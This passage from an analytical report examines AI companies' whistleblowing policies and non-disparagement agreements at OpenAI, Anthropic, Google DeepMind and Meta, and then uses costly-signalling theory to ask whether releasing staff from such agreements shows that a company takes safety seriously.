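She could do so anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI's Compliance team manages. Compliance would review her report with experts on the subject. It might conclude that the right people had already made the decision, or pass the report to senior leadership, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not treat this review as a formal investigation. In misconduct cases, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating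 circumstances. Its procedure for AI safety concerns has no such deadlines.

This is a real channel, but it falls short of the one the letter asked for. The researcher's report reaches the board only if Compliance sends it there. She can go straight to a regulator, but the policy does not offer her an independent organisation to report to. OpenAI says it cannot use metadata from the Integrity Line to identify her, but the policy describes no outside check on this. The policy's main text covers employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to OpenAI. Former employees appear only in an appendix for the European Union.

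The Information's article "OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy" described a revised OpenAI policy, and its account fits the January document. The article also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. A company may adopt a policy that it can later revise and still oppose a law that would make the same protection permanent.

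Anthropic had published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions Anthropic will take as its models become more capable. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to its president if they concern that officer.

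The researcher could use this channel only if the shortage of chips breached the scaling policy. Since Anthropic writes that policy, it could narrow what staff can report by loosening its commitments. Anthropic said that other policies cover other misconduct, but it had not published them. In one respect it went further than OpenAI, by committing to monitor compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews.

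AIWI praised Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish its policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That is a little generous, because three months earlier California had enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires anonymous reporting channels. But the SB 53 requirements AIWI lists concern how those channels work and what employees are told about them, so Anthropic does seem to have made its policy public voluntarily.

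### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI had been pressing companies to publish their whistleblowing policies since July 2025, when it launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies. More than 30 organisations and experts backed it, including Russell, Lessig and Transparency International, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). Kokotajlo also joined. The campaigners argued that outsiders cannot judge whether a reporting channel is safe if they cannot read its rules, and that publishing these rules would reveal no trade secrets. The EU's code of practice for AI companies supports them by giving publication on a company's website as one example of a healthy approach to risk, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted.

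AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish a policy. In January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published one.

### What the ratings measure

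On its campaign page, *AI Companies*, AIWI rates companies' whistleblowing transparency on three levels. A company reaches Level 0 by disclosing that it has a whistleblowing policy, Level 1 by publishing the policy, and Level 2 by publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports and complaints of retaliation. The page shows six companies at Level 0 or above, only OpenAI at Level 1, and none at Level 2. The page is out of date for Anthropic, whose rating AIWI raised in December 2025 after the partial publication.

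These levels measure how much a company has made public, so a company could reach Level 1 with a bad policy. AIWI also assessed the quality of OpenAI's policy. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment, found that the January revision at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the earlier version, but OpenAI said it was already working on the revision by then, so the campaign's influence is uncertain.

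The unaddressed recommendations matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to report. AIWI found no binding language that would let an employee enforce OpenAI's ban on retaliation beyond her existing legal protection. It also found no way to appeal the outcome of a report and no direct route to the board's safety committee. The policy did not commit OpenAI to several things that California law requires, such as monthly updates to whistleblowers and quarterly reports to directors. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do these things in practice.

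Even a well-designed channel may go unused. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggested that many did not know about or understand their company's system. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. These accounts come from people willing to talk to a campaign group and may not represent the whole industry, but they show how easily a company can undermine anonymity before anyone files a report.

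The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked the companies about their policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered in 2025, while the Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions. All four said they allowed anonymous reporting, though xAI said its policy specified no technical measures to protect a reporter's identity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies covered credible safety concerns even when no specific policy had been broken. xAI's covered only violations of laws and regulations, which would exclude most of the risks that worried the signatories.

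The survey gives outsiders some information about unpublished policies, but the companies supplied the answers themselves. Google DeepMind answered that it had a public whistleblowing policy and cited Google's code of conduct. The Future of Life Institute separately concluded that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy, because the code only outlines how staff can raise concerns and the detailed policies are internal.

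### Can staff now go public?

The survey also asked whether companies protected disclosures to outside parties, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the most protective answer, which was that they broadly protected such disclosures when internal channels failed. If that answer applied to journalists, the three companies would have come close to granting the letter's most demanding request.

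OpenAI's documents do not support that reading. In a note to its answer, the company cited only its protection for reports to government agencies. The January 2026 policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. A researcher who relied on the survey answer and gave the chip figure to a reporter could lose her job under that policy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not explain their answers, which are therefore weak evidence that they would tolerate a leak to the press.

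The appendix to OpenAI's policy for the European Union comes closer to the letter. It tells staff that the law may protect public disclosure if they have already reported a concern and nobody has acted in time, if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation. These resemble the signatories' condition that other processes must fail first. But they come from EU whistleblower law, and OpenAI has not extended them to its staff in California.

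The letter's signatories accepted a duty to use internal channels only where an adequate process reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI's process does not include an independent organisation. Under the letter's standard, OpenAI employees may therefore still take confidential concerns to the public, but the company's policy treats doing so as misconduct.

Companies have given staff somewhat more room to criticise them without revealing secrets. OpenAI's policy encourages critical debate inside the company and protects reports to the authorities, but it does not generally promise to let current employees criticise the company in public. Neel Nanda signed the letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and AIWI reports that he still leads a research team there. This is some evidence that the company tolerates criticism, but one senior researcher's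 experience with a letter addressed to the whole industry does not show how Google would treat a junior employee who criticised a particular product.

Google also kept a contract term that the letter had asked companies to abandon. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported that some of Google's British staff were still bound in October 2026 by a lifetime ban on criticising the company. Google then told staff it would not enforce the ban against people who leave.

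Legislation could give employees protection that companies have not offered. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is needed because, as the letter complained, ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover disclosures about substantial dangers to public safety as well as violations of law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

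The table compares the four principles with the companies' public commitments and, where they have published little, with their survey answers.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism and no loss of vested benefits | Largely met, except for mutual agreements | Largely met: it removed the clause from standard agreements and promised not to enforce old ones against safety concerns | Partly met: it promised not to enforce the British clause against leavers, but existing contracts still contain it | No public commitment found |
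| Verifiably anonymous reporting to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly met: it has an anonymous line and allows direct reports to regulators, but offers no independent body | Partly met: its published policy covers only breaches of the scaling policy | Unclear: it reports having an anonymous channel but has not published the full policy | Unclear: it reports allowing anonymity but specifies no technical safeguards |
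| Open public criticism, with trade secrets protected | Not met in its published policy, which protects internal reports and reports to authorities | No general commitment found | No general commitment found | No general commitment found |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information after other processes fail | Not met: it treats media leaks as misconduct, with legal exceptions in the EU | No clear commitment: it gave a broad survey answer without details | No clear commitment: it gave a broad survey answer without details | Not met: by its survey answer, it protects outside disclosure only to regulators |

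## Have other AI companies freed their staff to criticise them?

Staff at AI companies other than OpenAI had also promised not to criticise their employers. Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, and Google DeepMind had put lifetime ones in some British contracts. Both companies have since given up some of their rights under those clauses. Meta, which also builds large AI models, has instead used an exit agreement to silence a former executive.

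### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and presented it as the more safety-minded company, so a secret ban on criticism would embarrass it more than it would most companies. In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, alleged there that Anthropic had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and promise never to mention them. He also objected that the company had used money to get the signatures.

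Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the same discussion that the company had never tied these agreements to vested equity. It had, however, included non-disparagement terms "by default in severance agreements" and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had come to think this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to disclose that, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreement if they wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company.

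McCandlish's denial about equity and Habryka's complaint about money can both be true. If Anthropic had laid off the researcher with 3,000 vested units, she would have kept the units whether or not she signed, but she would have lost her severance if she refused. Anthropic was offering an ordinary severance agreement, while OpenAI's put vested equity at risk.

The agreements probably also went to a smaller share of departing employees. Others in the discussion pointed out that companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off. One employee who left Anthropic in mid-2023 said the company had never offered him such an agreement. McCandlish gave no figures, and he does not appear to have said whether people who resigned ever received the agreements.

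The sharpest dispute was over secrecy. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. Habryka replied that the agreements he knew of had plainly forbidden it, and that McCandlish's statement looked like a lie. A former employee wrote that the agreement had been "very explicit" in barring any discussion of its existence or terms, but thought McCandlish might not have known about it.

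McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one. Habryka pressed him to confirm outright that the company had asked staff to sign such agreements. The former employee's account is first-hand and specific, which makes it better evidence than McCandlish's general description. At least one agreement was therefore almost certainly unambiguous. It is unclear whether McCandlish knew this. Vox produced a document signed by Altman, but nobody appears to have produced one signed by McCandlish.

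A company can end up with a secret ban on criticism without anyone planning one. A start-up founder in the discussion quoted the standard severance letter his law firm had given him. One clause forbids disparaging statements about the company to the press, staff or customers, and a later clause makes the whole letter confidential. A departing employee who signs it cannot reveal the first clause without breaching the second. The founder said companies want the confidentiality mainly to stop other employees from learning how much severance a colleague received and asking for the same.

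Anthropic may well have started from a template like this, but critics of the company, citing former employees, later reported that it had rejected at least one departing employee's attempt to change the terms. If so, someone at Anthropic considered the objection and decided to keep the clause, which is harder to excuse than overlooking it.

Anthropic's concession was narrower than OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI had freed most of its former employees to criticise it on any subject, whereas McCandlish promised past signatories only that they could disclose their agreements and raise concerns about safety. The researcher could safely have complained that her team had too few chips, but she would have had less assurance in criticising Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of staff. Lobbying against a safety law might count as a safety concern, but McCandlish did not say who would decide. One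 participant asked whether Anthropic still meant to enforce the agreements against other kinds of criticism, and why it would keep the clause for past leavers if it thought the clause was wrong for future ones.

McCandlish told signatories with concerns to write to Anthropic's human resources department, and the former employee who had disputed his account later reported that the company had released them from their entire agreement. But a former employee who has to ask for a release alerts the company that they may be about to criticise it.

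Like OpenAI, Anthropic made a reservation about mutual agreements. McCandlish wrote that the company would continue to honour its own non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations, including those in mutual agreements. This wording is less clear than OpenAI's exception because it commits Anthropic to keep its promises but leaves unclear whether the former employee must keep hers. Anthropic later added a commitment about safety criticism to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gave staff something more formal to rely on than a co-founder's forum comment.

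### Google DeepMind

The clause at Google DeepMind came to light more than two years later, through a dispute about military work. In April 2026 Google announced a deal that let the Pentagon use its AI models in classified settings. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that about 600 employees signed a petition that month urging the company to stay out of such work. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that the contract allowed "any lawful government purpose", with restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without appropriate human control.

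Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, doubted that Google could enforce those restrictions. He told the BBC that the company seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little ability to see what they were. Kirsch had signed a confidentiality agreement in 2024 that contained a non-disparagement clause. He has said that he objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure to Google in September 2026, and that nothing changed. He resigned in October.

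Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later the same month. She had joined in 2023 and used machine learning to help electricity grids route power more efficiently, according to HR NEWS in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. On 21 October she told the BBC that she was leaving over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She spoke out even though, she said, her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. That day Kirsch posted the clause from his own agreement on X and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever". He also objected that it made no exception for protected disclosures.

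British law provides that exception whether or not the contract mentions it. IBTimes UK cited section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which voids a term in a worker's agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. But the Act protects only certain disclosures, such as information about crimes, breaches of law or dangers to health and safety. An employee who says Google should not work with the Pentagon is giving an opinion about company policy, and the Act may not protect her. An employee with a protected disclosure to make could still read the contract and conclude she must keep quiet.

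Google's staff agreed to its clause under different conditions from OpenAI's leavers. Many signed it as a condition of employment, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). A researcher who objected would have had to turn down the job or persuade Google to change its paperwork before she had any leverage. She could not wait until she left and forgo some severance instead. Since Kirsch's clause was in a confidentiality agreement, a new recruit could easily have mistaken it for an ordinary promise to keep secrets. There is no report that Google attached vested equity to the clause.

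### The protest inside Google

After Liguori's interview, current staff in Britain checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion of it on an internal messaging platform. Some criticised the clause openly, and others posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state.

Most of what outsiders know about the protest comes from The Washington Post, which reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees who would not give their names. This shows that the clause existed and that people objected to it, but not how many of Google DeepMind's British staff had signed it, when Google began using it, or whether employees in other countries had agreed to something similar.

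The anonymous employees connected the clause to AI risk more directly than Liguori had. One told the Post that the public can often learn about the technology's harms only from the people who work on it, NDTV reported. Another doubted that Google could enforce the clause, but thought it would still frighten colleagues: "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." That inference about Google's motive is too quick, because large companies keep many old terms in their templates without much thought. But the effect on staff is the same whatever the motive, because a researcher who cannot afford to test the clause in court has good reason to obey it.

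Google said staff did not need to take concerns outside the company, telling the BBC that it had dedicated channels for raising them and strict policies against retaliation. Liguori said in the same coverage that colleagues were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk". Both claims are hard to check from outside, but the two employees spoke to the Post anonymously because they feared action by the company, which fits her account better than Google's.

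### What Google conceded

On 30 October, nine days after Liguori's interview, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires to remove "the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". Google did not change the contracts that staff had already signed or say whether it would.

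Employees now have different rights depending on when they joined:

| Person | What the contract says about criticism | What Google has added |
|---|---|---|
| New hire on the updated terms | Forbids it during employment but not afterwards | Nothing further |
| Current employee whose existing contract has the clause | Forbids it during employment and for life afterwards | A promise not to enforce the clause once she leaves |
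| Former employee whose contract had the clause | Forbids it for life | A promise not to enforce the clause |

If a researcher who joined in 2024 and a colleague who joined in November 2026 both resigned and published the same criticism, only the first would be breaching her contract, and she would be relying on Google to overlook it. Current staff told the Post that Google should also remove the clause from existing contracts, which would give them legal certainty. If Google really does not intend to use the clause, it would lose little by agreeing, since it could write to the affected staff and amend their terms.

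Neither concession helps current employees who want to criticise Google. The new terms drop only the restriction that continues after employment, and the executive's promise concerned people who leave. This matters because current employees know about unreleased models and about decisions the company can still reverse.

Google's promise, as reported, was broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because it was not limited to safety. That difference would matter to Liguori. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to present military contracts, not to the possibility of an AI catastrophe. She told the news programme Democracy Now! that the danger lay in "a specific human choice" to integrate AI systems without red lines, and she thought that attention to rogue models let company leaders escape blame, HR NEWS reported. Under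 a promise that covered only safety concerns, she would have had to argue that the use of AI in war is a safety matter. A company's lawyers might dispute that, though many people would agree with her.

Google does not appear to have taken legal action against Liguori or Kirsch. It also does not appear to have announced any further change since its 3 November statement, so the lifetime clause seems to remain in the older contracts.

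### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta's case is about enforcement. Sarah Wynn-Williams worked at Meta, then called Facebook, for seven years and became a director of public policy. In her 2025 memoir, *Careless People*, she alleged that the company had developed censorship tools to gain access to China, that its leaders had undermined the free-speech principles they professed, and that managers had brushed off sexual harassment. The book was not mainly about AI risk. Meta disputes its claims and calls it defamatory. The company says it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

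Meta relied on an agreement Wynn-Williams had signed when she left. It took her to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge, and obtained an interim award that bars her from promoting the book. She could face a penalty of up to $50,000 for each breach, according to TechRadar's *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"*.

The restriction was still in force in mid-2026. On 31 May Wynn-Williams sat silently on stage at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, while the journalist Carole Cadwalladr and the law professor Tim Wu discussed her book. Her lawyer, Ravi Naik, said Meta had written that it would treat even her attendance as a breach. He also said the award covered her "agents", which barred him from promoting the book on her behalf, according to Geo News' *Sarah Wynn-Williams' lawyer reveals he too is barred* (2026). Meta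 maintained that the award was binding and that it was entitled to ask her to observe it. The award is still called interim, and no final decision appears to be public.

Organisers and interviewers who never signed anything with Meta may also take care not to expose a guest to a $50,000 penalty. The festival removed copies of the book from sale during the event, in case selling them counted as promotion by Wynn-Williams. After she won a Freedom to Publish prize at the British Book Awards, the broadcaster Emily Maitlis interviewed her. Baggs and Maitlis recount in *Why Emily Maitlis asked the Facebook whistleblower to leave* that Maitlis asked her to leave the studio before discussing the legal action with another author.

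Wu called this "private censorship". He objected that a powerful company could use a contract and an arbitrator to suppress discussion, whether or not what the author says is true. Meta did not need to prove the book false, because a non-disparagement clause also covers true criticism. Meta could fairly reply that Wynn-Williams had agreed to the terms, and that a company has an interest in enforcing them when someone it dismissed accuses it of serious misconduct.

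The award has not kept her allegations from the public. Her publisher can still sell the book, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that Meta had worked "hand in glove" with China, which the company denied. But Meta has mostly prevented her from explaining the book and answering challenges to it. A comparable order might harm a former AI researcher's case more. Readers can follow a story about executives without the author's help, but they may well need the researcher to explain why a test result was alarming or whether the company's rebuttal addressed it.

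This is one case, and it concerned a social media executive, but it gives former AI employees reason to take an old non-disparagement clause seriously when a company says only that it has no plans to use it. Meta does not appear to have released any group of former staff from such clauses, and it is not publicly known whether its AI researchers sign them.

### xAI, Microsoft and Mistral

No public document appears to show whether xAI, Microsoft or the French developer Mistral asks its AI researchers to promise not to criticise the company, or whether any of them has released people from such a promise. This lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, since the public didn't know about Anthropic's agreements either until Habryka wrote about them, partly because some of the people who could have described them had promised not to. Companies could settle the question by publishing their standard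 employment and severance terms.

### Did any company move before it was exposed?

The order of events is the best available evidence on whether these companies acted on principle or under pressure.

| Company | Earliest known warning inside the company | First known change | Clause becomes public | Company announces a concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About April 2024, when its legal team noticed the equity provision, by Kwon's account | May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | 18 to 23 May 2024 |
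| Anthropic | Not known | From 1 June 2024, in standard agreements | Summer 2024 | In reply to Habryka's allegation |
| Google DeepMind | September 2026, by Kirsch's account | Not dated; "recently" as of 3 November 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 30 October 2026 to staff, 3 November to the public |

Anthropic has the best claim to have acted before its own agreements were exposed. If McCandlish's date of 1 June is right, the company was already removing the clause when Habryka made his allegation. But OpenAI's agreements had been exposed by then, and OpenAI had written to its former employees only nine days earlier. Any company with similar agreements could see that journalists might look at them next.

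Anthropic also began with the change that helped its past critics least, since removing a clause from a template protects only people who have yet to leave. McCandlish's reply contained the first public assurance to people who had already signed. Until then, someone with a secrecy term had no safe way to ask former colleagues whether they were in the same position. One participant in the discussion argued that Anthropic should have disclosed all this when the OpenAI story broke. The start-up founder was more forgiving, because legal changes take time and people have much less to lose in severance than in vested equity. Both points are fair, but a company can tell former employees that they may speak before it finishes rewriting its contracts. McCandlish ended by asking readers to keep up the pressure on Anthropic and other developers.

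Google had far more warning, because it had watched OpenAI and Anthropic go through this in 2024 and, Kirsch says, he had complained through a formal process a month before the clause became public. The change for new hires is undated, and "recently" could mean before 21 October. If so, Google had begun a limited reform without being prompted by the press, and Kirsch might not have known about it. Google could clear this up by giving the date. Its promise to people who had already signed came only after the resignations and the internal protest.

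No AI company is known to have released its former employees from non-disparagement agreements before someone outside its management made the issue public. This record probably leaves out some companies that behaved better. Reporters would have had nothing to expose at a company that never used these agreements, or that dropped them years ago and told its former staff privately.

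## When does freeing staff to speak show that a company takes safety seriously?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made concessions to people who had already signed agreements, but only after someone outside management raised the issue. A company that was careless about safety might have done the same, so a release is evidence of good character only if a careless company would have been less willing to grant it.

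Employers face much the same problem when they hire. They cannot see how good an applicant is, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good.

### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed how an employer could learn something about applicants from their education even if it had taught them nothing useful. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Each unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money.

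Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 she gets without studying. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she studies. The employer then finds that the educated workers are worth 2 and keeps paying them that. The same holds for any threshold between 1 and 2 units.

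Education is a costly signal here because it costs good workers less than bad ones. Spence also described pooling, in which good and bad applicants all get the same education, so the employer can't use it to tell them apart. Suppose half the applicants are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2, and the employer pays the average of 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Even the less productive applicants gain by studying, because they keep 1.1 after the cost of their education. Everyone therefore studies, and education remains an entry requirement because the employer never hires anyone without it and never discovers that some uneducated workers would have been worth 2.

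An AI company that frees its staff to speak is like the job applicant, and recruits, regulators and the public are like the employer, because they cannot observe how carefully the company handles dangerous technology. For simplicity, we can call a company safe if its conduct mostly matches what it says about safety, and unsafe if it has a lot to hide.

Spence's hiring model only partly fits AI companies. It assumes many applicants who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and an employer who learns from repeated rounds of hiring. There are only a few frontier AI companies, and people watch them for years. A company might keep a promise simply to protect its reputation, so even a statement that required no sacrifice could deserve some trust. But outsiders have seen only a handful of releases from non-disparagement agreements, so they have had little chance to learn whether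 they interpret them correctly.

### A cost that comes later

Releasing staff from non-disparagement agreements costs a company very little at first. It pays lawyers to redraft some contracts and write to former staff. The greater harm to the company comes later, if those people have damaging things to say and decide to say them.

The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, contrasted two ways for a government to show that it means what it says, and the distinction fits this case well. The government can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a public threat that will anger its own citizens if it later backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, explains that a government incurs a sunk cost immediately and in every case, but incurs a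 tied-hands cost later and only if it fails to follow through.

Releasing staff from non-disparagement agreements is mainly a "tying hands" signal. It also resembles a product warranty, which LibreTexts, an online textbook library, classes as a "default-contingent" signal because the seller makes no significant investment at the start but faces costs if the product turns out to be bad. Like a warranty, a release is an imperfect signal. Even a safe AI company will have a few former employees with embarrassing stories, just as a careful manufacturer gets some returns.

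The strength of the signal also depends on whom the company releases. Freeing people who have already left exposes the company to stories about past events, and behaving better from now on cannot reduce that exposure. If the company also stops binding future leavers, it raises the expected cost of future misconduct. This gives it a reason to behave well, but only as long as it cannot withdraw the freedom. For example, if freedom to speak adds 20 percentage points to the chance that a damaging story comes out, and each story does $5 million of harm, then every new episode the company would want to hide costs it another $1 million on average.

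*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI. It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender would be harmed politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to make good on them. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. A company suffers no penalty for breaking such a commitment if nobody finds out, but employees who are free to criticise the company make discovery more likely. A promise to give the safety team a share of the company's chips is therefore more believable if the company also frees the team to complain.

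The same study counted Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product as a sign of good intent, because waiting meant giving up possible revenue. It rated the safety document OpenAI published alongside GPT-4 as a less effective sign, because the earlier launch of ChatGPT had set off a rush among competitors and overshadowed it. Outsiders could roughly estimate the revenue Anthropic gave up, since they could see a rival's product on sale, but they cannot estimate how much harm a company risks by freeing staff to speak, because that depends on stories they have not heard.

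A release that seems to put little at risk may impress few people, even if an unsafe company would have had a lot to lose from it. In Quek's experiments, tied-hands and sunk-cost signals were more credible than costless ones only when their cost was high. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both kinds of signal shaped their judgements of resolve. Both studies come from research on international relations, and they measure what observers believe, which may differ from what the signal would justify.

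### The condition for an informative release

A release separates safe companies from unsafe ones when

cost to a safe company < benefit < cost to an unsafe one.

If the benefit of releasing staff outweighs the losses for a safe company but not for an unsafe one, only the safe company gains by releasing them. If the benefit outweighs the losses for both or for neither, both companies make the same choice, so that choice doesn't show which one is safe.

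The expected cost of a release is

damaging stories × added chance that each is told × harm per story.

The release matters to the extent that it makes stories more likely to come out, since some come out anyway through leaks, lawsuits or people who speak despite their contracts. If a story has a 10 per cent chance of coming out while the non-disparagement clause is in force and a 30 per cent chance afterwards, the release adds only 20 percentage points.

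Suppose a safe company has 2 damaging stories that its staff could tell and an unsafe one has 10. Releasing staff from their non-disparagement agreements raises the chance that each story is told by 20 percentage points, each story told costs the company $5 million, and the release brings either company a benefit of $5 million. The expected cost of the release is 2 × 0.2 × $5 million = $2 million for the safe company and 10 × 0.2 × $5 million = $10 million for the unsafe one. Only the safe company would release its staff, so an observer who knew these figures could be certain which company was safe.

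The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations on the same invented figures show.

| Change to the example | Benefit | Cost to the safe company | Cost to the unsafe company | Who releases staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5m | $2m | $10m | Only the safe company |
| Confidentiality cuts the added chance to 5% | $5m | $0.5m | $2.5m | Both |
| A scandal raises the price of refusing | $13m | $2m | $10m | Both |
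| The safe company's staff are more outspoken (60%) | $5m | $6m | $10m | Neither |
| As above, and the unsafe company's staff are more guarded (5%) | $5m | $6m | $2.5m | Only the unsafe company |

Confidentiality agreements matter so much because many damaging stories will stay untold, or attract little attention, if staff cannot reveal the evidence. In the example, an unsafe company that keeps these agreements in place can release its staff from non-disparagement at a cost of $2.5 million and gain $5 million. Other restraints on staff would have the same effect. With these numbers, a release separates the safe company from the unsafe one only if the added chance is between 10 and 50 per cent. Below that range both companies can afford a release, and above it neither can.

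The formula also counts every damaging story equally, although many have nothing to do with AI risk. Suppose a company is careful with its models but has a badly behaved executive, so it has 2 stories about safety and 8 about him. A general release would cost it as much as it costs the unsafe company, so it would refuse. Spence noted a similar problem with education, which can reveal one kind of ability but not another. A promise that covers only safety concerns, such as Anthropic's in 2024, avoids this problem because it would cost the careful company $2 million and a company with 10 safety stories $10 million. The narrower promise gives staff less freedom but might be better evidence about safety.

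Companies may also misjudge what they have to hide. Executives who believe their company is safe might know of 2 damaging stories when their staff know of 10. They would release everyone from their agreements, expecting to lose $2 million, and then lose $10 million. The release would show that the executives thought they had little to fear, which is reassuring about their honesty but much less reassuring about their models.

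### What a company gains

The benefit comes mostly through hiring and reputation. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in March 2026 describes AI researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some who choose employers for their values. At least two senior people left OpenAI, citing values and principles, after it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings. One of them, Max Schwarzer, joined Anthropic, which had lost its Pentagon contract after asking for safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

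Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company had lost only two employees to a recruiting drive by Meta in 2025, while OpenAI had lost "several dozen", and that Anthropic had not changed its pay to match Meta's offers. He made these claims at an investor conference, and people may have stayed for other reasons, such as the rising value of their shares. His account is reasonable evidence that a reputation for principle helps an AI company keep staff, but it does not concern non-disparagement agreements. Recruits could also see that Anthropic had lost a large customer because of its stand, whereas they would have to guess what a company might lose by releasing staff from these agreements.

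If a release did help to keep even one highly paid researcher, it could be worth far more than the $5 million in the example. That would not necessarily make it more informative, because an unsafe company needs researchers too, and a benefit above $10 million would persuade both companies to release their staff from the agreements.

The benefit also depends on what people expect. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers communicate good intent, treats a signal's meaning as dependent on how a community uses it. If few companies free their staff to speak, a recruit may admire one that does. Once most have done so, she may take it for granted and distrust a company that refuses. Companies then keep offering the release because they would look bad without it, just as workers keep getting the qualification in Spence's pooled market. That would be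 good for employees, even though recruits could no longer use the release to choose between employers.

### Releases under pressure

The benefit in the inequality is how much better off a company is if it releases staff than if it refuses, so a scandal can raise it even if nobody admires the release. Suppose journalists expose the clause, and a company that kept it would lose $13 million through resignations, failed hiring and bad press. Releasing staff now costs both companies less than refusing, so both do it. This is a serious objection to treating OpenAI's release, which came within days of the first press report, as strong evidence that the company takes safety seriously.

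An earlier release would not necessarily have been easy, even for a safe company. Before anyone knows about a clause, a company that announces its removal also has to admit that it had one. It might gain only $1 million in goodwill, less than the $2 million that the release would cost the safe company. Neither company would then release its staff, and observers would be wrong to conclude that both had a lot to hide. This may be partly why the companies waited.

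So with the original costs, a release is informative when the benefit is between $2 million and $10 million. In that range, the pressure is enough to make a safe company release its staff but not enough to force an unsafe one to. Anthropic was probably closest to this position in June 2024, after OpenAI's scandal but before its own. However, the change it began making that month covered only future agreements, so it cost less than a full release and was weaker evidence.

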